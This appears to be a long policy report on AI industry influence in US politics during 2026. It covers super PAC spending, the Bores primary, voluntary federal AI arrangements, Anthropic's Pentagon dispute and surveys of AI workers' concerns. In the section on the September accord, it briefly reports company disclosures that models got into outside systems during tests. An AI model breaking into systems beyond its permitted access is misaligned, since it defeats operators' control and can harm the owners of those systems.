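Leading the Future started in August 2025. It says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead. Public First followed a few months later to counter it. Each network has one arm that backs Democrats and another that backs Republicans.

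| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation under a single national standard | Stronger safeguards; no federal freeze on state laws without adequate federal rules |
| Large known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna ($25 million) | Anthropic ($40 million, not for elections); its chief executive Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
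| Sum it says it raised | Over $140 million by April 2026 | Over $80 million by the end of June 2026 |
| Arm for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Arm for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |

The figures for donations to Leading the Future come from *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The groups announced the totals themselves, as reported in *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (Axios, 2026). These totals are hard to compare with official filings. All the AI super PACs together had raised only $107 million by mid-August, according to figures in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026), so the announced totals must include pledges or money that went to nonprofits.

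Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit, and many people wrongly assumed the money would pay for election advertisements, as Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* recounts. When Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million in July, it said that both gifts were only for public education and policy work and could not be used to influence any candidate's election. The restriction may matter less than it appears to, since a group with $40 million for education can save its other donors' money for campaigns. Amodei's personal gift went to the super PAC.

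Leading the Future, which wanted lighter AI rules, had announced the larger total, but by late June its side had spent $22 million on elections, compared with nearly $28 million by groups that wanted stronger safeguards. These figures come from Transformer's count in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026).

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Much of that money went to one race. Alex Bores, a former computer engineer who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act as a state legislator, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future paid for advertisements against him, and Public First and others paid for ones supporting him. Micah Lasher, another state legislator, won with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second.

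Reports of the spending disagree, mostly because they count different groups. Final figures for spending against Bores are all a little over $8 million. Sataua puts spending in his support at about $15 million, counting only Public First, while Rogelberg gives $19 million for every super PAC that favours AI safety rules. Citation Needed's itemised list, *Recent expenditures*, includes advertisements from two more of these super PACs, Guardrails Alliance and You Can Push Back. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, had also pledged $3.5 million. His pledge alone would explain most of the gap between Sataua's and Rogelberg's totals.

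Sledge's total of $21.3 million for the two main networks is harder to reconcile with the other figures, because it leaves only about $13 million for Public First. But by any of these counts, AI groups spent considerably more to help Bores than to stop him, and he still lost.

Factors other than the two networks' spending may also have affected the race. Rogelberg reports that Lasher was expected to win and that Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, contributed $10 million to support him. A March poll by Public First Action had Bores at 20%, one point ahead of Lasher, after nearly $2 million of attack advertisements (Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*). Many voters were still undecided, so the poll is little help in estimating how much support Bores lost to later attacks.

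Leading the Future also gained very little on policy. Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too, and after winning he pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. He told the AI companies that he would not take his cues "from either of you". Citation Needed's *Elections* records whether the industry got the result it wanted in each race, which typically means that a candidate it supported won or one it opposed lost. By that measure, the primary was a success for Leading the Future, even though the winner's position on AI was much the same as Bores's.

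The network may have cared more about influencing other politicians than about this seat. Molly White, who runs the Citation Needed tracker, said before the vote that one junior member of Congress was unlikely to have much effect on AI law, and that the super PACs were mainly sending a message to other candidates (Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). Bores had warned that the attacks would deter other legislators from regulating AI. He later said they "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026).

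### The November election

Leading the Future became much more cautious after the primaries. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on general-election races and still had $34 million. Sledge calculated that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him that the companies had underestimated how much people despised data centres.

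The total of $79 million covers 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, primaries included. It leaves out state races, where Leading the Future, for example, funded a group backing Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, according to WYSU (2026). Sataua gives these results for some of the closer congressional races:

| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican), from American Mission and Building the Future, which supports data centres | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
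| Nebraska, Senate | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican), from Public First | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
| Florida, 25th House district | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat), from Leading the Future; $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican), from Public First | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Montana, 1st House district | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican), from Leading the Future | Conceded, trailing 45.7% to 51.5% |

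*These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that Graham received over three times as much as any other candidate supported by AI industry groups. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) puts the spending on Graham at $2.7 million, but that figure counts only American Mission's spending. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, attacked her over the money, calling her "Data Center Darline". Andrews won in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

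Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That fairly describes who will sit in Congress, but Public First can't take much credit for it. Democrats won nearly everywhere that year, and most of the Republicans that either network backed in the closest races lost. Leading the Future, the opposing network, had claimed an early victory after the first primaries in March (Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*). Stan reports that by October OpenAI's Sam Altman was saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

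### Does the money decide who wins?

Strong candidates attract more donations, so simply comparing spending with votes exaggerates the effect of money. In 1994, the economist Steven Levitt avoided this problem by studying US House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. Changes in their spending made very little difference to the vote. Kalla and Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate is that campaign contact and advertising have no effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election.

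Other researchers have found larger effects in less prominent contests. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns could persuade voters in primaries and ballot measures, where party labels don't help people choose. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* found that advertising mattered much more in races for lower offices than in presidential races (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022).

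Outside spending may also have a cumulative effect across many small races. *The Business of American Democracy* (Klumpp, Mialon and Williams, 2016) compared states where *Citizens United* struck down a ban on corporate election spending with states that had no ban. In the states that lost their bans, Republicans' chances of winning a lower-house seat rose by about four percentage points.

A super PAC has the best chance of changing the result in an obscure primary. The two AI networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, with mixed results. In Illinois, Think Big spent more than $1 million on a candidate who lost, according to Fortune (2026).

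The networks chose whom to support, so their records of wins and losses are a poor guide to their effect. A group that backs nineteen incumbents in safe seats and one loser in a close race can report a 95% success rate without changing anything. The losses in November are also weak evidence that the money had no effect. Graham might have lost by more without the money, or she might have done better without the nickname.

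### Does it change what candidates say?

Voters often can't tell that an advertisement is connected to AI. Before the Texas primary in March, American Mission spent about $372,000 on one that called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and didn't explicitly mention AI (Texas Tribune, 2026). Gober won the nomination. Avoiding the subject makes sense when few people choose a candidate because of it. When the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI ranked 29th in importance, although it had risen faster than any other issue.

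Researchers know less about how money affects candidates' speech than about how it affects votes. *Firm Donations and Political Rhetoric* (Cagé, Le Pennec and Mougin, 2024) compares French candidates' printed manifestos before and after the country banned corporate donations in 1995. Candidates who lost corporate money wrote less about their local presence and the economy, so corporate donations seem to affect which subjects candidates raise. But those companies gave directly to candidates, who could expect to lose the money if they displeased the donor, whereas a super PAC has no such relationship with a candidate it attacks.

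In 2026 the attacks made AI more prominent in several races. After the New York primary, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) described supporters of AI safety rules as "far from silenced". Andrews made her opponent's funding an issue, and in Ohio Sherrod Brown campaigned against data centres and won back a Senate seat, two years after cryptocurrency money helped defeat him. These examples include only people who chose to speak, and a candidate who dropped AI from a speech after seeing what happened to Bores would go unnoticed. No one has published a comparison of what candidates said before and after they learned of the threat.

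### Do legislators vote differently out of fear?

Studies of ordinary campaign donations mostly find little effect on votes in Congress. *Why Is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed nearly 40 studies. In about three-quarters of cases, donations had no statistically significant effect on how legislators voted, or had the opposite of the expected effect. But those donations were subject to legal limits, and donors tend to give to legislators who already agree with them.

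Election money may influence legislators even when it is never spent. In *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013), Chamon and Kaplan model an interest group that threatens to fund a legislator's opponent if she votes against the group's wishes. If she gives in, the group doesn't have to spend the money, so official spending records can show only a small part of what influences her. The model also predicts that groups with a narrow interest will give mainly to candidates who are going to win easily, and Chamon and Kaplan found this pattern in House elections from 1984 to 1990.

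Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats late in 2026, which fits the prediction. But a group with no influence might do the same to avoid embarrassment. Low spending in contested races could mean that legislators have already given in, or that the network has stopped trying to influence them.

A threat also becomes weaker as more legislators ignore it. Suppose a group can afford to attack five legislators, and an attack lowers a legislator's chance of re-election by ten percentage points. If only five legislators oppose the group, each can expect an attack and loses the full ten points. If fifty oppose it, each has a one-in-ten chance of an attack, which lowers their chance of re-election by one point on average. Bores was unusually exposed because few politicians were known for regulating AI. In the Congress that meets in January 2027, he would have served with many more such politicians.

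The best evidence that independent spending can change policy comes from the states. *Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy* (Gilens, Patterson and Haines, 2021) examines states where *Citizens United* struck down bans on independent spending by companies. Those states then adopted policies friendlier to companies on issues that affected business broadly, while policies with little effect on companies did not shift. The study can't separate the effect of electing different people from the effect of frightening those already in office. It also covers general corporate interests such as taxes, on which companies agree more than they do about AI.

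Cryptocurrency is the closest comparison, but it is weaker evidence that election spending works than AI donors seem to have hoped. In June 2025, 18 Senate Democrats, including Slotkin and Gallego, voted for the stablecoin law. Fairshake had tried to pick candidates who were already open to the industry's case, so those it backed might have voted the same way without its money. The law also had the president's support and faced much less public hostility than AI does. Slotkin and Gallego have since called for new congressional committees on AI.

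The 2026 results show that large sums could not protect the industry's allies from a bad year, and that attacking one advocate of regulation did not stop others from winning. They provide very little evidence about whether sitting legislators fear super PACs, because Congress held no vote on a general AI law that year. A researcher could learn more from the next Congress by comparing members who are retiring, and so have nothing to fear from a super PAC, with similar members who plan to run again. If the retiring members were clearly more willing to vote for strict AI rules, fear of super PAC spending would be one plausible reason. Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million, enough for two more campaigns on the scale of the one against Bores.

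### A few donors and everyone else

Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave Leading the Future $75 million between them. Matching that with $100 gifts would take 750,000 donors, about the population of a House district. On the other side, Amodei and five Anthropic employees gave Public First's super PAC more than $2.2 million, according to a Bloomberg report cited in InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026). Amodei gave $1 million, so the employees averaged over $240,000 each, far more than most people who work with AI could afford.

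Sums like these don't guarantee a result. Elon Musk spent more than $200 million to help elect Ken Paxton to the Senate from Texas, and Paxton lost. Logan Phillips, an election forecaster, told Gioino that outside spending predicts results poorly and that donations from individuals predict them better. Those donations don't necessarily cause the victories, because people tend to give to candidates they already like, so the donations may simply reflect the candidates' popularity.

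Even when they lose, very large donors have an advantage over other individuals because they can choose which politician gets national attention. Bores was one of 150 members of a state assembly until a few investors targeted him as a warning to other politicians. He could answer their attacks on television because other rich people disagreed with those investors. A candidate whose position appealed to no wealthy donor would have had to rely on volunteers and small donations. Voters in dozens of towns did stop data centres despite being outspent by the industry, but they were voting directly on the question. In a congressional race they choose a person, and a few thousand donors and a low-turnout primary may have narrowed the choice before most of them vote.

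## What power does an AI company have because the government depends on it?

A company with structural power may not need super PACs or lobbyists to tell politicians what it wants, because officials can see for themselves what the country would lose if the company did less.

*Politics and Markets* (1977), by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, is the classic account of why governments accommodate investors. A government can forbid companies to do something, but it can't easily order them to build a factory, so it has to make building one worthwhile. In a 1982 article, *The Market as Prison*, Lindblom described the loss of investment that follows an unwelcome rule as an automatic punishment, because it happens without any threat when companies see that a project is no longer profitable.

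Governments regulate business all the time, so this argument alone overstates companies' power. Pepper Culpepper, another political scientist, stresses that companies and governments depend on each other, so the balance of power varies. He and Raphael Reinke compared the British and American bank rescues of 2008. HSBC, a healthy British bank that earned most of its money abroad, could refuse capital from the British government. Healthy American banks accepted capital they had not wanted, because they needed the American market and could not risk antagonising their regulators. On this account, a company has the most power when it can do without a government that needs it.

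### What governments need from AI developers

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Officials also want advanced models for defence against hackers. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed them to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such models.

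Officials know much less about a model than the people who trained it. They can run their own tests, but usually only if the developer cooperates, which is why the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) works through voluntary agreements. The companies' spending on data centres gives a president another reason to accommodate them, especially if the president fears that China will overtake the United States.

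Suppose officials want 90 days to examine each new model before its release. A model that can find security flaws for an attacker can also find them for a hospital, so a long review leaves hospitals exposed for longer. A developer that resents the delay might also share less about its next model. An official who foresees these problems may settle for 30 days before any company complains. A researcher who later looked for lobbying would find no letter or meeting that explained the shorter review.

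Trump seemed to reason this way on 21 May 2026, when he called off the signing of an earlier version of the June order. He said he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). But he reportedly did so after David Sacks, his former AI czar, raised concerns (BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, 2026). That would be ordinary persuasion by someone with access. The two explanations are hard to separate, because Sacks's concerns would have meant little to Trump if he had not already thought the country needed the companies to move fast.

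### Three voluntary arrangements in four months

Trump signed the revised order on 2 June, and his administration made two more arrangements with AI developers before October.

| Arrangement | Who wrote it | What companies promised | Penalty for not complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | White House | Nothing; the order invited them to offer models for review | None |
| Framework, final by 3 August | Federal officials, with developers | Not public | Not public |
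| Accord, 29 September | Mark Zuckerberg, with help from Jensen Huang and officials | Internal controls, internal checks, outside audits and board oversight | None |

The June order gave the director of the National Security Agency, the government's electronic intelligence service, the power to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", organisations that the government and the developer choose together to receive it early. The public could wait longer than 30 days because the partners come first, though news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release.

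The Next Web reports that the order followed weeks of conflict inside the White House and that the May draft made 90 days of testing mandatory. But BGR says the review was voluntary in both versions, and that some in the industry had wanted only 14 days.

How much the companies gained from the cut from 90 days to 30 depends on what would have happened otherwise. On the measure that Dür and colleagues use, a company that wanted 14 days scores +60 if the alternative was the May draft, because the limit moved from 76 days above its preference to 16. If the alternative was no order and no review period, the same company scores −2, because 30 days is two days further from 14 than zero is. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the change a "minor win" for the industry. He thought Sacks had lost the larger fight, since Trump signed "practically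 the same document".

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework with developers. That period ended on 1 August, and two days later a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) relays a report that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta would see a draft at a meeting with the Office of the National Cyber Director. If the text was already final, the companies may have been able to change little. The administration still had not published the framework in September. Officials have a good reason to keep the tests secret, since publishing them could help attackers or let developers train models to pass them. Keeping the companies' commitments secret is harder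 to justify, because outsiders then can't check whether the companies are meeting them.

The September accord took only about a week. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation that Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had at a state dinner for Xi Jinping. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that he was sitting next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and sent round a draft before the executives had lunch with Trump on 29 September. Politico's sources, cited by Stan, said Huang and administration officials helped shape the text. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder came to the lunch, but neither company signed.

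Trump signed the accord with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed that companies should monitor their most capable models for dangerous abilities during training and use, and ensure that the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the hacking clause to recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had got into outside systems during tests. An internal team and an independent auditor would check the controls and report to a committee of the company's board. The accord sets no deadlines. It allows that laws or regulations might eventually make sense but does not commit anyone to support them.

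### What it costs to break a voluntary commitment

Earlier promises of this kind have a mixed record. In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft, and others joined later. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 of the companies on their public disclosures about keeping these commitments. The average company earned a little over half the points, and 11 scored zero for protecting weights. Some of those 11 may have protected their weights without describing how, but outsiders could not tell them from companies that had done nothing.

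Trump called the September accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. A company that ignored it could still face action from the Federal Trade Commission for deceiving consumers, or from shareholders for false statements that affected its share price. Either would have to identify a specific false claim, which is difficult when the promise is broad and has no deadline. California's SB 53 is firmer. It lets the state seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework, although that is a small sum for these companies.

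Officials can also punish a company with powers unrelated to its promise. The June order's section on model review expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, but it leaves other laws unchanged. Within two weeks of the order, the Commerce Department had imposed the export controls that took Anthropic's models offline. According to SiliconANGLE, officials feared foreign adversaries would use Fable, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos model, to attack American companies and infrastructure. The White House also told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Developers know that officials can do this, so they may feel pressure to submit their next model for review even though the review is voluntary.

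### Did the companies write their own rules?

The accord is the best evidence that they did. One chief executive drafted it, another gathered support for it, and the president signed what they brought him. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) interprets the accord as making self-regulation Washington's official response to a series of AI safety failures.

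But writing the text is not quite the same as having leverage over policy. Trump already opposed mandatory rules, so without Zuckerberg's draft there might have been no accord, and the companies would have promised less. They would gain much more if the accord persuaded Congress that a law was unnecessary. Sacks encouraged that conclusion by announcing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, but Zuckerberg and Amodei called the accord only a start. Democrats still plan legislation to require independent testing.

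The June order further supports the view that the government gained something that Congress could have taken years to achieve by law. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's client alert, describes the order as the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release. It also points to "significant institutional architecture" behind the order's voluntary form, including the classified benchmarks.

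But the government could have quickly obtained some of this information under the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used to make developers report their safety tests. The law may be less suited to forcing a company to hand over an unreleased model, and the company could have challenged such a demand in court. Voluntary access was therefore probably faster, and it came with help from engineers who know how to run the model.

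The June order gave the government information but very little authority. If officials find a dangerous ability during the 30 days, the order does not let them stop the release, so they would have to persuade the developer or turn to another law. The order did give officials a real role in deciding which models deserve scrutiny, whereas companies chose most of the terms in the accord. Outsiders cannot judge the framework until the administration publishes it.

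### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested what happens when a company refuses a government that uses its products. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The California court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see what the department did with Claude.

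That autumn the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but wanted to keep those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. He said that if Anthropic did not give in by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would ban Claude as a danger. He also warned that he might instead treat Claude as a necessity and use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply it without restrictions.

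Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and his department then gave its staff up to 180 days to remove Claude (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The government more often applies this label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, 2026).

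Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of them in different courts. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the government's measures in March while the case continued. On 27 August the judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and had not given the company a proper chance to respond first. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The judge added that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

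The appeals court in Washington, however, declined in April to suspend the designation under the other law, a 2018 statute on supply-chain security, and on 25 September upheld it by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that using Claude posed a national-security risk. At the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority had suggested that Claude's unpredictability and the government's distrust of Anthropic could be enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

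The rulings concern different laws, so a court could in principle uphold one designation and strike down the other. Their constitutional conclusions are much harder to reconcile. The California judge found a violation of free speech, while the Washington majority held that Hegseth had not exceeded any constitutional limit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

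On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November, so the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the 2018 law still stood at the start of December 2026, despite Anthropic's court victory in California.

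### What Anthropic's refusal achieved

In January Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts. Anthropic objected to this policy, but the dispute did not make him withdraw it. The company kept its own model out of two uses, at least on paper, but the department could look for a supplier that would allow them.

The main weakness of structural power is that the government can switch to a rival when several companies make similar products. If the military valued the best available model at $10 billion a year and the second best at $9.5 billion, losing every developer would cost it $10 billion a year, but losing the best one would cost only $0.5 billion. The industry therefore has far more power than any one company in it. If all the leading developers refused the same term, the Pentagon could not switch to another of them, but companies that agree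 among themselves to refuse a customer's terms risk an antitrust case.

Dependence can also make a government want to get rid of the company it depends on. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier able to withhold technology, or attach conditions to it, creates an operational risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. Any army would worry about a supplier that might cut it off during a war. But the argument applies to every AI developer, so it is a better reason to use several suppliers than to bar contractors from dealing with one.

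The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. After the ban, the department kept negotiating a contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close". In late August officials were discussing uses for Mythos with the company. A few days later the administration was divided, with the Pentagon standing by its ban despite remarks by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Amodei signed the White House accord four days after his company lost in the Washington court. Being useful did not protect Anthropic from punishment, but it probably helped keep the company involved in other decisions.

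Refusing the government was expensive, but Anthropic could afford it better than most companies. It told the Washington court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The judges weighed this "relatively contained risk of financial harm" against interfering with the military during a war. Anthropic could pay lawyers in two courts and had many other customers. TechNet, CCIA and two other technology associations filed a brief supporting it, as did Dean Ball, who had helped to draft Trump's AI Action Plan. The associations' members had an interest in the case because the government could treat any federal contractor the same way.

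The government needed AI developers, but it needed Anthropic less than Anthropic needed its tolerance. Culpepper and Reinke's comparison helps to explain this imbalance, because Anthropic is in the position of the American banks, not HSBC. Its home government can restrict its exports, investigate it and discourage its customers, and it can't easily move its staff and computing power to another country.

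### Companies and countries with less to withhold

A small developer can refuse to cooperate without officials noticing. SiliconANGLE names four companies that were invited to the August meeting, all among the largest developers. Smaller developers may also escape the review, because the June order covers only models with advanced hacking abilities. But if the framework becomes the basis for a law, they might have to follow rules that their biggest competitors helped to design.

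A developer can be small by world standards and still matter to its own government. Mistral is much smaller than OpenAI, but it is France's leading AI developer. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued that the EU's AI Act should let developers of general-purpose models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. French ministers wanted a national competitor to the American companies, so they had a reason to protect Mistral whether or not it asked. Mistral also lobbied, so it is difficult to separate the effect of its lobbying from that of the ministers' own interest. The final Act still imposed duties on developers.

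Firms that only buy AI have some structural power in their own industries, as employers and investors. A bank that lends to half the country may persuade the government to be lenient on banking rules. It has little such power over advanced AI, because no developer or AI regulator depends on any one bank. When the government's export controls took Anthropic's models offline in June, businesses that had built products on the models had no say in the decision. Very large customers are the exception, particularly cloud companies that also supply developers with computing power.

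Governments that host no leading developer can still have leverage if companies want their customers. Companies take the EU's penalties seriously because few want to lose the European market. But companies can also withhold products. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal model, which could handle images as well as text, in the EU because the rules were too unpredictable. Britain is more vulnerable to such pressure. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American, and British testers need developers' consent to examine new models. Ministers made their March 2026 copyright decision partly because they feared losing developers' products.

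A country like Colombia has a much smaller market to withhold, so a developer would lose little by ignoring its demands. The country's access to the newest models also depends on the American government. Under the June order, that government and the developer together choose which organisations get a covered model early, so a foreign hospital or ministry would have to persuade both.

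## How wide is the gap between what practitioners worry about and what they can change?

The staff of an AI company can withhold their work, which gives them leverage that few governments have. Companies compete for a fairly small number of skilled people, so AI practitioners (the people who build, deploy, study or oversee AI systems for a living) can sometimes change what their employer does. They have much less influence over national policy, although only governments could deal with many of their worries.

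### What AI researchers worry about

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on what is probably the largest survey of AI researchers so far. Most respondents were optimistic, and just 9% thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 survey. In the summer of 2024, the researchers emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers. Their response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but they analysed answers from only 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. About three-quarters of these 4,260 worked in universities or research organisations.

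When the researchers named the one thing that worried them most, 10.6% mentioned malicious use, 9.9% misuse, 8.8% misinformation and 7.1% jobs. Only 3.4% named existential risk, such as human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues present this result as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term dangers, but it depends partly on how they sorted the answers. They had separate categories for controlling AI (4.0%) and for superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), so the three together could account for as much as 9.4%. Combining malicious use and misuse would also make a much larger group.

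In an earlier survey, the research group AI Impacts asked for probabilities and got more alarming answers. It invited about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 replied. Half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises that framing, and O'Donovan and colleagues object to treating researchers as if they could forecast such things. A researcher can believe there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about misinformation, because misinformation is already a problem.

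In the 2024 survey, regulation came up in 4% of researchers' answers about their main worry, and some of those researchers feared too much of it. But two-thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the effects, and a majority thought industry had too big a role in setting research priorities. According to Tech Brew (2025), 29% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible and about four in ten did not.

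Researchers may have become more cautious since then. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of respondents to a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The surveys asked different questions, so comparing them can't show how far opinion has moved. Someone can oppose developing AI as quickly as possible without wanting to slow it down.

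Few employees of the leading developers take part in this kind of research. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts in AI risk. Of the 227 listed by type of employer, nine worked for frontier AI companies and twelve for governments. What the companies' employees say and sign in public may therefore be better evidence of their views than surveys, though it covers only people willing to be named.

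### Worries about an employer and worries about a country

An engineer who thinks her company tests its models too quickly can ask for more time. But if she thinks every company is racing, a delay at her own company may achieve little.

In a 2026 Movchan Agency survey of AI workers, 82% said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*). Asked why, 42% said they feared that the industry would blacklist them, and 40% feared losing equity, the company shares that form part of many technology workers' pay. This is weak evidence about safety, because the question also covered concerns about accuracy and capability, so the 82% would include an employee who kept quiet about an exaggerated sales claim.

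In *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people in Ireland and the UK about company practice and regulation. All worked for employers that had built AI into their main business. Thirteen described a rush to adopt AI without properly considering the risks, and ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility. Fewer complained about public policy. Six thought regulation was struggling to keep up with the technology, and five thought fines were too low or not effective enough. The interviews were mainly about assessing AI systems at work, which may explain the difference. The researchers also recruited people through their own professional networks, and none of the interviewees was a machine-learning engineer.

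Policy and security specialists are more pessimistic about governments. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, surveyed 350 foreign policy experts in 2026. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report that only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI. More than 70% thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change.

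The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey of 111 national security professionals, including former under secretaries and retired senior officers. Of these, 61% put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of US leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such risks, supported the survey. All Tech Is Human, a non-profit network, collected concerns from 275 people through a form on AI governance. Tweed and Polgar's *The Missing Foundation in AI Governance* ranks slow and fragmented regulation first among ten themes in the responses. People who fill in such a form already care about governance, so the ranking shows little about AI staff in general.

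These experts may understand AI better than the public does, but many of them share most Americans' frustration that it isn't regulated more. In a 2026 poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

### Twelve decision-makers

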